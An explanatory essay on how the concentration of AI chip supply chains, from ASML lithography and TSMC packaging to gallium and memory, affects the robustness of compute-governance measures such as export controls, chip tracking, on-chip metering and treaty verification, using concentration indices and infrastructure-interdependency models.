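# How concentrated chip supply chains affect the fragility of AI safety mechanisms

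## How AI chips are made and which safety plans depend on them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Data centres hold thousands of these chips, which supply computing power, or compute. Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using huge quantities of data, and then to run it for users. Very few companies can make the chips. Several steps in the manufacturing process are chokepoints, meaning that they have only one to three suppliers and buyers have no alternative.

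Those chokepoints interest people who worry about what advanced AI might do, because it is much easier to stop someone from buying a machine that only one firm can build than to stop them from copying a file. Many proposals for detecting, limiting or halting dangerous AI development (safety mechanisms, for short) therefore act on the chips and the firms behind them. But an earthquake, a blockade or an export ban could take away most of such a firm's output. AI developers would then lose their supply of new chips, and the safety mechanisms might also be weakened.

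### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out the circuits, which have about 80 billion transistors in the H100, using specialised software that comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* estimates that designing a chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars. AMD designs and sells competing chips, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own.

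The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC, in Taiwan. TSMC cannot make chips without lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that has sold machines that use it. Nikon and Canon make other kinds of lithography machines.

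Printing is only one step in making a chip. The foundry lays down thin films of material, prints a pattern, etches away the unwanted material, cleans the disc and repeats the cycle. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites OECD figures of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA supply most of the other equipment. Their machines do different jobs, so a factory that lacks one kind cannot make up for it with more of another.

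A processor running a large AI model has to move the model's numbers in and out of memory at great speed. High-bandwidth memory makes this possible by stacking several memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory stacks into one unit with very dense wiring between them. TSMC also dominates this step, with a process called CoWoS, so the chip may never leave the company between printing and packaging.

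Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron mount the packaged chips in servers and racks. The racks then go to a data centre, where they need power, cooling and fast networking to run. Marciniak notes that a shortage of switches or optical parts can delay computing capacity even after the chips have arrived. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the largest cloud businesses, which rent computing power to customers over the internet.

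Chipmaking also depends on raw materials. The silicon discs, called wafers, come largely from two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. Helium, a by-product of natural gas, cools wafers during processing. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ore, and China produces almost all of it. It is used mostly in power electronics, lasers and radio chips, so an AI data centre needs it more for the equipment around the processors than for the processors themselves. A shortage of even a cheap material can stop a factory if the material must be extremely pure and a new supplier would need months of testing.

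### Why compute looks governable

The standard case for governing AI through the chip supply chain comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, written by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They divide the inputs to an AI model into data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone can copy them easily once they are published. Compute comes from physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of those objects make them a good means of governing AI.

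First, compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one building that draws megawatts of power and needs permits and heavy cooling. The paper acknowledges that a determined state could hide a data centre underground, and that finding a building does not reveal which models run inside it.

Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by pulling out a cable. By contrast, the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, which was easy to spread because it was only an idea. Two users also cannot have the same processing time on the same chip.

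The third property is that compute is quantifiable, unlike the talent of a research team. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, which gives a rough ceiling on what their owner could train.

The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain, with ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as the obvious examples. It differs from the other three because, according to the paper, it strengthens them. When one foundry makes nearly all the chips, it is easier to count them and to refuse them to a buyer. The paper adds that the supply chain could change, and that this could change how governable the chips are.

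Most industries face rules on how people use a product. Sastry and colleagues look further upstream, to computing hardware, because a finished AI model is too easy to spread. Thieves may steal a copy, and a single copy runs on relatively little hardware. Training still needs a great deal of hardware in one place, which gives a regulator a chance to notice it. They do not claim that this covers everything, since better algorithms reduce the compute a given ability requires, and some dangerous specialised models never needed much. They also disagree among themselves about which compute policies would be desirable.

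The claim that compute is quantifiable looks strongest on paper but weakest in practice, because regulators can measure compute in principle but mostly don't. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but the developer supplies the count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical means of checking such reports.

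### The plans that use the chain

Export controls are the oldest of these plans and the only one in force on a large scale. A government forbids the sale of certain chips, or of the machines that make them, to certain countries unless the seller has a licence. The United States imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and has revised them several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, also requires a licence to export chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same rule gives foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to treat an advanced chip as exempt, so the controls are also enforced where chips are made.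 The declared aim of export controls is national security, and they are relevant to AI safety in the narrower sense only because proposals for wider limits rely on the same enforcement methods.

An export licence covers only the moment of sale, and chips can change hands afterwards, including through smuggling. Registries and location checks are meant to track chips after the sale. A registry records who owns each chip and where it should be. To check the location, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away, so a smuggler can't use delay to fake a nearby location. The method assumes that the reply comes from the chip being checked, which holds only if nobody has extracted the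 chip's secret key.

Experts and industry disagree about how well this would work. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, favours timed signals backed by physical inspections. The report predicts that such a system would produce useful leads at a bearable cost, but says its shortcomings have had too little attention. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, has called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalls Nvidia staff saying in private that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite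 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. In mid-November, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the act in the annual defence bill.

On-chip mechanisms are features built into a chip that report its location or use, or limit its use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second, small processor that monitors the chip's work and can enforce rules on it. The owner or a group of states might set those rules, depending on the arrangement. No such device is ready to install. Ansari lists on-chip metering, which counts operations inside the chip, among the mechanisms that still need research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough of the world's chips would carry it. The second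 period depends on manufacturing, because the feature spreads only as fast as new chips replace those already in use.

Oversight through cloud providers needs no new hardware. Many developers rent their chips from companies that already keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power they draw. A government can require these companies to verify who their customers are and to report very large jobs. The United States began to do this with an executive order in October 2023 but revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training from such records with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work. A customer can also split a job among several providers, and a developer that owns its data centres doesn't appear in cloud companies' records.

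The most demanding plans are international agreements in which states would cap or stop the training of more capable models and let others verify that they had done so. Article V of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would gather the vast majority of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. The drafters would accept something less drastic if chips had better security, but with today's chips they see no feasible alternative short of destroying the stockpiles. Much of the inspectors' equipment would be ordinary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes jointly monitored gates and cameras to show whether anyone adds or removes chips, and rates the gates as feasible within two years. Checking what the chips compute is much harder. On-chip mechanisms would give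 inspectors the clearest view, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) they have severe, unsolved security problems.

### The same firms on both sides

These plans depend on the supply chain to different degrees. Cloud oversight could continue for some time without new chips. Export controls work because the targeted countries cannot easily buy chips elsewhere, and an on-chip mechanism reaches the world only if Nvidia designs it into its chips and TSMC builds them. But all of these plans rely heavily on the fourth property Sastry and colleagues describe, the concentration of the supply chain. That concentration lets a government influence the whole industry through one company, but it also means that a fire at that company could disrupt the whole industry.

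Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economist's study of how concentrated each layer of the industry is, describes how one failure or decision by the sole supplier of a hard-to-replace input can affect everything downstream. Safety plans rely on the supplier's decisions having this effect, but they are also vulnerable to its failures. Akimitsu also argues that the main danger is losing the input altogether. A higher price would matter much less, because each input is a small part of the final cost. Buyers of AI chips could pay double for gallium and barely notice, but paying more would not help them if ASML stopped shipping.

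If a disruption removed all or most of such a supplier's output, it could cause a pause, in which developers stop building more capable models because they lack chips, without any agreement to stop. The chips already installed would keep running, however, and developers might still achieve a good deal with them. The disruption could also lead to racing, in which developers hurry and cut back on safety work because they fear that a rival with a larger stock of chips will get ahead. It could also weaken monitoring by making it harder for governments and inspectors to tell who holds AI chips and what they are using them for. More than one of these could happen at once, since a shortage that stops one developer may make another hurry.

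## What makes a supplier a chokepoint

Whether a supplier is a chokepoint depends on whether buyers could use something else, how long a replacement supplier would need to start production, and who has the power to stop deliveries. A supplier can have a strong hold on buyers by one of these measures and a weak one by another. People often call a supplier a chokepoint because of its market share, which is easy to measure but only describes who sells what today.

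A supplier's market share doesn't always show how hard it would be to replace. Akimitsu reports that five firms have about 70 percent of the chip-factory equipment market. The machines do different jobs, so even in a market that seems fairly competitive overall, a firm with a modest share may be the only practical source of one kind of machine. Conversely, if one firm makes nearly all of a product that others could start making within a year, losing that firm would disrupt supply for about a year.

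The damage from losing a supplier depends on buffers, meaning stocks, spare capacity or substitutes that can cover the loss for a while. A factory with eight months of material in its warehouse can keep running through a six-month gap in supply.

A government has legal control over a supplier if it can forbid the company to sell, and physical control if it can seize the company's factories or cut them off. For some chip suppliers, one government may have legal control and another may have physical control.

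### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers. If one firm has 90 percent of a market and another has 10, the index is 90² + 10² = 8,200. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 1.2 for the 90/10 market. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

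Akimitsu applied the index to successive steps in the AI supply chain, using figures as of July 2026. The last column below shows how many equal-sized suppliers would produce each score.

| Step | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
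| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Packaging scores 8,100 and not 8,200 because Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers that the data name individually. The scores are therefore minimums.

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises steeply from the finished model back towards the physical inputs. This holds for most of what goes into a chip, but not for every raw material. Copper mining, near the start of the chain, scores 1,206, about the same as model use. Some of the data are also rough. The model figure comes from a single platform that passes users' requests to many models, and the cloud figure measures revenue, not computing capacity. The difference between 1,150 and 1,410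 therefore means little, but the gap between either figure and 8,100 is too wide to be explained by bad data.

The lithography score needs more care because it follows directly from how Akimitsu defines the market. An index for all lithography machines, including those of Nikon and Canon, would be lower. Akimitsu limits each market to products that buyers can substitute for one another. That is sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as a substitute before calculating the index.

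### Expensive inputs and cheap ones

A supplier with most of a market can often raise its price. How much this matters to the buyer depends on the input's share of the final cost. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in the input's price multiplied by the input's share of that cost. (For large price rises, this assumes that manufacturers keep using the same amount of the input.) If gallium accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a power converter and becomes ten times as expensive, the converter costs 0.9 percent more. If an input makes up 40 percent of the cost, doubling its price adds 40 percent.

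Buyers are therefore vulnerable to price rises when an input is costly, and to shortages when it is cheap but essential. Hardware is the costly input in an AI data centre, so developers would certainly notice if Nvidia doubled its prices. Electricity is the largest expense of running a model, according to Akimitsu, but it is small compared with the cost of buying the equipment.

A buyer who loses a costly input is no better off than a manufacturer without gallium. So the distinction is more useful for cheap inputs, where it shows that a price rise is a poor measure of the danger. It also helps explain why nobody fixes the problem in advance. A buyer saves almost nothing by finding a second source of a cheap material, and that source may not survive. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all abandoned gallium production when cheaper Chinese metal appeared.

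### Two firms on one island

The index also doesn't measure where suppliers are located. If a second Taiwanese company took over half of TSMC's packaging business, leaving each with 45 percent of the market, the index would fall from 8,100 to 4,050. The market would look much safer, but a blockade of Taiwan would still stop both firms. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several suppliers that seemed independent.

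The market for high-bandwidth memory is a real example. It scores 4,174, which is what three firms with shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would produce. If Micron, the only one outside South Korea, is one of the two smaller firms, counting the Korean firms as a single supplier raises the score to about 6,600. Akimitsu finds a much larger gap among developers of leading AI models. They score about 500 by company but more than 5,000 by country, because nearly all are American or Chinese.

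Whether to count suppliers by company or by country depends on the disruption being considered, because a bankruptcy removes one company, while a war can remove a whole country's factories.

### Counting connections

Market shares don't show who depends on whom, either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps dealings between organisations to find out. The researchers started with 36 organisations that they class as major model providers and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, investments and similar deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted relationships, such as one company supplying chips to another, from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting dataset covers about 9,700 organisations and other actors. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 matched the source on every point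 they looked at, four could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status.

Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints by sorting the organisations into clusters with many shared connections and counting each organisation's partners outside its own cluster. They argue that the network is sensitive to the failure of organisations that link many clusters. In computing hardware, Nvidia has the most outside partners, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. TSMC is eighth, with 27, and ASML is not in the top ten.

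This can't be right as a ranking of chokepoints, because AMD depends on TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC depends on ASML. The method counts partners, but ASML needs only a handful of customers to be indispensable to the whole industry. The choice of starting points also distorts the ranking, because Cen and colleagues searched by name for 36 organisations that include Nvidia but not AMD, TSMC or ASML. They acknowledge that their coverage is biased towards large model providers and that public documents leave out private deals.

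SpringRank produces a more plausible result. It scores an organisation higher the more it supplies others and the less it receives from them. Among organisations with at least 50 recorded supply links, TSMC comes top with 1.60. But Groq, a much smaller chip company, comes second with 1.41, so being far up the supply chain evidently doesn't necessarily make an organisation hard to replace.

Cen and colleagues also calculate a concentration index for computing hardware. It comes to about 540 on Akimitsu's scale, which would suggest a highly competitive market. The figure is so low because they count reported relationships rather than sales, and they say an index based on revenue would probably be higher.

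### Denying access and gathering information

An irreplaceable supplier also gives power to any government that can command it. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies how states exploit networks that businesses built for their own convenience. Its two cases are the internet and SWIFT, a service based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between some 11,000 banks and other financial institutions.

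"Weaponized Interdependence" describes two powers of a state that controls a central node, meaning an organisation or place through which much of a network's traffic passes. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others access to the node. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else, is the power to gather information from whatever passes through the node. Among AI safety plans, export controls rely on the chokepoint effect, while chip registries and reports from cloud providers rely on the panopticon effect.

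A state can have the power to collect information or the power to cut other countries off without having both. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the orders, as well as a node on its territory. They found that the United States could require internet companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. With SWIFT, the United States and its allies could do both, as long as they agreed. Similarly, when the United States revoked its 2023 executive order on AI, it gave up a legal basis for making cloud companies report large training jobs, although the companies were still on its territory.

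Denying access also gives the other side a reason to look for an alternative. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

### ASML and gallium

ASML comes closest to being a chokepoint in every sense. The nearest substitute for its extreme ultraviolet machines is its own older deep ultraviolet machines, which would not help if ASML itself stopped operating. Factories can print fine patterns with the older machines by going over the same layer several times. Chinese factories have kept making advanced chips with the Western machines they could still buy, according to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on the industry. However, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) notes that older equipment can only do so much.

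Legal control over ASML is divided. The company is Dutch, but the US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would ban sales to China of immersion scanners, the most capable of the older machines. The Senate's version would also end servicing, which would extend control to machines already sold. Some 350 of them are running, by @lithos_graphein's account, and they need ASML's parts and engineers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). He has an interest in opposing the act, because ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's sales to come from China. Still, the reaction he predicts is the same one that Britain's cables provoked in Germany.

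The panopticon effect is weaker than one might expect from a sole supplier. In June 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick was pressing ASML over a suspicion that one of its extreme ultraviolet machines was operating in China. ASML denied that any had reached the country (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Keeping track of millions of chips will not be easy if a government and the only manufacturer can disagree about where a bus-sized machine is.

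Gallium has almost the same index as ASML's machines, but lost supply would be much easier to replace. The metal has no good substitute, but Western companies already refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product from which producers extract gallium, and leave nearly all the gallium in it. They could extract it by adding equipment to existing plants, without opening a new mine. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc processing could yield five times the current world output, and companies in at least six countries have announced projects since 2023. World production is about 909 tonnes a year, so a useful stockpile would take up little room.

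Legal control over gallium, by contrast, is clear. China began requiring export licences in 2023. In December 2024 it told exporters to expect refusal if the buyer was American (CSIS, *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*). It suspended that ban in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension, but only until January 27, 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). A separate ban on exports to US military users is still in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

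The US Geological Survey estimated that a Chinese ban on exporting the metals gallium and germanium to the US could cost the US economy $3.4 billion, about half of it in semiconductors, according to *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. That is a modest loss for a material that scores nearly 10,000, but the estimate doesn't cover a halt in Chinese production.

### Nvidia and TSMC

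Nvidia's large market share does not make it a chokepoint, because AI development would continue without its chips. Akimitsu gives the leading seller of AI chips, evidently Nvidia, about 86 percent of the market, which puts the index at 7,400 or more. But buyers could switch to AMD's chips or the ones that the big cloud companies design, although switching would be slow and expensive because developers have written a great deal of software for Nvidia's chips.

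Nvidia is far more valuable as a place to apply rules. It is an American company, so the US government can tell it whom to supply, and its sales records show where most new AI chips go first. This gives the United States both of the powers Farrell and Newman describe, though neither extends very far beyond the first buyer.

The danger with TSMC is losing the supplier itself. Most of the alternatives to Nvidia's chips also come from TSMC's factories, so switching from Nvidia to AMD wouldn't help a customer if TSMC stopped production. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but engineers would have to rework each design for a different manufacturing process, and neither company could quickly take on TSMC's volume. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced processor manufacturing at 92 percent. The figure comes from a 2021 study, so newer factories abroad may have lowered it.

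Taiwan's government has direct legal authority over TSMC, and the United States has influence through its export rules, which also cover foreign factories that use American technology. But neither government can guarantee physical control of TSMC's factories. A blockade could cut them off from fuel, chemicals and customers even while those rules remained in force.

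## How a failure spreads from one supplier

If a blockade stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan, Nvidia would soon have no finished chips to sell. Server makers would run short some time later, and a government rule requiring location checks in all new chips would cover hardly any chips, because so few would be made. The size and timing of each loss depend on how strongly each system relies on the others. Engineers first studied this problem in power grids, water systems and telephone networks, and most of the useful methods come from that work.

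### Four kinds of dependency

A water company needs electricity for its pumps. If the power station also needs that company's water for cooling, each can stop the other, and the two are interdependent. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, treat an interdependency as two one-way dependencies and argue that analysts have to understand each one. One dependency may be far stronger than the other.

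Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, classified interdependencies as physical, cyber, geographic or logical. American homeland security analysts use this classification more than any other. Rinaldi and his colleagues had recent cases to work from, including the failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite in 1998 and California's long power crisis.

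A physical dependency involves goods or resources. TSMC cannot finish packaging an Nvidia processor until the memory stacks arrive.

A cyber dependency involves information. If Nvidia's design software stopped working, TSMC could keep printing the designs it already had, but Nvidia could not finish its next design.

Two sites have a geographic dependency when they are close enough for one event to hit both, even if neither supplies the other. TSMC's chip factories and packaging lines in Taiwan are an example.

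Logical dependencies were originally a category for whatever did not fit the other three types of dependency. Petit and Lewis, in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, tie them to human decisions. For example, when China banned gallium exports to the United States, the price outside China rose sharply, according to Akimitsu, even though no refinery had broken down and no port had closed.

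Different types of failure call for different remedies. A stockpile of memory stacks protects TSMC against a fire at SK Hynix but doesn't help a designer whose software has failed. A second factory in another country can keep production going after an earthquake, but it may not help against a government's decision, since export rules can reach factories abroad.

Lewis and Petit call a dependency first-order when a system uses a supplier's product directly, and second-order when it relies on something that its supplier needs. The rollout of on-chip monitoring has a first-order dependency on AI chips and a second-order one on the foundry, and ASML is one step further back. Someone who checked only the direct suppliers of a monitoring scheme would miss ASML. Akimitsu cites research showing that the usual measures understate exposure to foreign shocks because they miss links further up the chain.

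### Cascading, escalating and common-cause failures

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly also describe three ways failures combine. One is a cascading failure, in which a problem in one system causes a problem in another. For example, if TSMC stops production, Nvidia has nothing to ship and a data centre opens late.

In an escalating failure, one disruption worsens another that has a separate cause. Suppose an earthquake damages a TSMC factory in the same month that a fire at a parts maker leaves ASML short of spares for TSMC's machines. The fire will delay repairs to the machines that the earthquake broke.

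The last type is a common-cause failure, such as a blockade of Taiwan. A real disaster can easily involve more than one type of failure. The blockade, for example, would also cascade through TSMC's customers.

Planners can prepare for cascading failures by tracing the supply chain downstream, and for common-cause failures by mapping where suppliers are located. Escalating failures are harder to foresee because almost any two disruptions might interact. Petit and Lewis describe this type of failure as still poorly understood.

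### The inoperability model

The most widely used way to quantify a cascade builds on Wassily Leontief's economic model of how much each industry buys from every other. *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (Haimes and Jiang, 2001) adapts that model to failures. It tracks each system's inoperability, the share of its normal function that it has lost, instead of dollars of output. Inoperability is 0 when a system is working as planned and 1 when it has stopped.

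Inoperability is the shortfall from planned output, which matters in an industry that grows quickly. If a foundry plans to double its output this year but makes only half the planned amount, its inoperability is 0.5, even though it is making as many chips as last year.

The model is a single equation:

q = Aq + c

Here q is the list of inoperabilities, one for each system, and c is the initial shock. A is a table of dependencies, in which each entry gives the inoperability one system suffers per unit of inoperability in another. The unknown q appears on both sides because each system's inoperability depends on that of the others. Solving for it gives q = (I − A)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

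The following illustration uses made-up numbers and does not come from Haimes and Jiang or any other published model. Its four systems are a foundry, the supply of AI chips, new data-centre capacity and the rollout of on-chip monitoring. The monitoring is a safety mechanism, but it enters the equation in the same way as any other user of chips.

An earthquake costs the foundry half its output, so c is 0.5 for the foundry and 0 for everything else. Chip supply depends on the foundry at 0.9, new data-centre capacity depends on chips at 0.8, and the monitoring rollout depends on chips at 0.5. The losses follow by multiplication:

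- Chip supply: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- New data-centre capacity: 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36
- Monitoring rollout: 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225

The damage shrinks along the chain because every dependency is smaller than 1. This is a result of the numbers chosen, not a finding about AI supply. The 0.5 for monitoring is especially open to question because it assumes that half of the rollout could go ahead without new chips, perhaps through software updates to chips already in use. If engineers had to build the feature into the silicon, the dependency would be 1 and the rollout would lose 0.45, the same as chip supply.

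Suppose the foundry also depends on AI chips, with a dependence of 0.1, because it uses them to help design lithography masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. The loss of 0.45 in chip supply then adds 0.045 to the foundry's loss, which adds 0.0405 to the loss in chip supply, and so on. Each round is 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) times the size of the one before, so the foundry's total loss is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.09), or about 0.55. Chip supply loses 0.49, data-centre capacity 0.40 and the monitoring rollout 0.25.

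So the feedback makes every loss about a tenth larger. Even that estimate is probably too high for the first few months, because the foundry would design its masks on chips it already owned, and those would keep working when deliveries of new ones fell.

The equation produces impossible results when feedback is stronger. If the foundry's dependence on chips were 0.6, its calculated loss would be 1.09, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 1. Haimes and Jiang present the linear equation as a first approximation to a more general model of risk. Such approximations are most reliable when the shocks and feedbacks are small.

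### Where the dependencies come from

An analyst who wanted real numbers for A would probably use national accounts, as most users of the model have done. Unfortunately, because these accounts record who buys from whom, they are more useful for estimating the effects of lost customers than of lost supplies.

A two-industry example in Barker and Santos's *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model* shows why. The first industry's dependence on the second is 0.5, which is its sales to the second ($500,000 a day) divided by its total output ($1 million a day). When the second industry breaks down, the first suffers because it loses the buyer of half its goods. The calculation doesn't consider whether the first industry can still get the parts it needs.

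A table built in this way would show a shutdown at TSMC hurting ASML, which would lose a major customer, but would show little effect on Nvidia, which would lose its product. This is backwards for a chokepoint, so the 0.9 between foundry and chips would have to come from people who know how many chips other factories could make.

The damage to suppliers can, however, spread to their other customers. In November 2008, Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, asked the US Senate to rescue Ford's rivals General Motors and Chrysler. The three companies shared many suppliers, and Mulally feared that the collapse of either rival would disrupt Ford's production within days. AMD could be in a similar position if Nvidia failed and caused a shared supplier to fail.

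The unit used to measure losses also affects which industries appear worst hit. Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, describes a study for a US commission on electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy with which a high-altitude nuclear explosion can wreck electronics. The study traced the effects of a power failure through nearly 500 sectors of the economy. Coal, railways and kitchenware were among the worst-hit industries by share of function lost, while property and retail ranked near the top by money lost.

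Inoperability is a better measure for safety mechanisms than economic loss, because their financial losses would nearly always rank low. A chip registry might employ a few dozen people and sell nothing, so it could fail completely without visibly changing an economic total.

### When the scarcest input sets the limit

In the linear model, a system that loses part of an input suffers only part of the damage. Economists also use a harsher bottleneck rule, in which inputs are combined in fixed proportions and the scarcest one determines output. A bicycle maker with 100 frames and 50 pairs of wheels can make 50 bicycles. Under this rule, if everything in the chain needs the foundry's chips and nobody has a stockpile, every system loses 0.5.

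| System | Linear model | Linear model with feedback | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| AI chip supply | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| New data-centre capacity | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Rollout of on-chip monitoring | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The choice of model matters most for the safety mechanism, whose loss more than doubles. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take about four years to spread once developed. If that means a fixed number of new chips, and if the disruption lasted the whole time, a loss of 0.225 would extend the four years to about five, and a loss of 0.5 would extend them to eight.

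Each model is accurate for some links in the supply chain. Suppose one foundry makes nine in ten AI chips and another makes the rest. If the first foundry's output halves and the second's stays the same, total supply falls by 45%. The linear model gives exactly this figure, while the bottleneck model overstates the loss. The bottleneck model is accurate for memory, because a processor that needs six memory stacks is useless with three, and extra processors can't make up for the missing stacks.

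The bottleneck rule sometimes gives a smaller loss than a linear model. Suppose the supply of processors falls by 50% and the supply of memory by 30%, and each finished chip needs both. A linear model with full dependence on each adds these to get a loss of 80%. The actual loss is 50%, because the shortage of processors leaves memory to spare. In a common-cause failure, adding up the damage to each supplier can therefore count the same missing chips twice.

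A chip shortage may also do little harm if something else was already scarcer. Akimitsu reports that a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection. If developers had enough chips for 100 new data halls a year but enough power for only 60, they could lose half the chips and still fill 50. New capacity would fall from 60 halls to 50, or by about 17%.

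Haimes gives two conditions for using the linear model. The change should be small compared with the whole economy, and buyers should have no important substitutes, unless the analyst works out the effect of substitution separately. Halving TSMC's output might count as a small change for the American economy as a whole, but it would be an enormous loss for the chip industry. The bottleneck model is therefore the better guide for the first months after a large loss at a supplier like TSMC or ASML. The linear model becomes more useful later, as buyers find other sources and redesign their products, but by then the dependencies it assumes will have changed too.

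### Stocks and delay

Neither version includes time. The equation gives the losses after they have spread through the system, but stocks can delay them for months. For example, eight weeks' stock lasts sixteen weeks if deliveries fall by half.

The dynamic version of the model adds a rate of adjustment:

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[Aq(t) + c(t) − q(t)]

In each period, a system closes part of the gap between its present loss and the loss given by the static equation, and K sets how large that part is. Suppose chip supply in the example closes a fifth of the gap every week while the foundry stays at 0.5. Its loss is 0.09 after one week and 0.40 after ten, and it approaches 0.45. The same K governs recovery, so a system that deteriorates slowly also recovers slowly. A warehouse, by contrast, delays the damage without delaying the repair.

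Barker and Santos therefore model inventory separately. In their two-industry example, a disruption cuts the second industry's production by 15 percent, a loss of $300,000 on the first day. Without stock, the two industries together lose about $2.15 million over 30 days. With $400,000 of finished goods in the second industry's warehouse, they lose about $1.64 million. The stock lasts little more than a day, but by the time it runs out, repairs have begun to restore production.

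At the moment the stock runs out, Barker and Santos drop the linear rule. They use the larger of an industry's lost production and the loss passed on to it by other industries, instead of adding the two. So their model also contains a little of the bottleneck approach.

They also ran the model on American data for 15 sectors, each with a 20 percent loss of production. Only manufacturing, wholesale and retail held stocks. Eight of the other twelve sectors, including mining, utilities and transport, did better as a result, without paying for any stocks themselves. If Nvidia kept a large reserve of finished chips, the organisers of a monitoring scheme would benefit in the same way. But Nvidia would bear the cost and have little reason to consider that benefit when deciding how many chips to keep.

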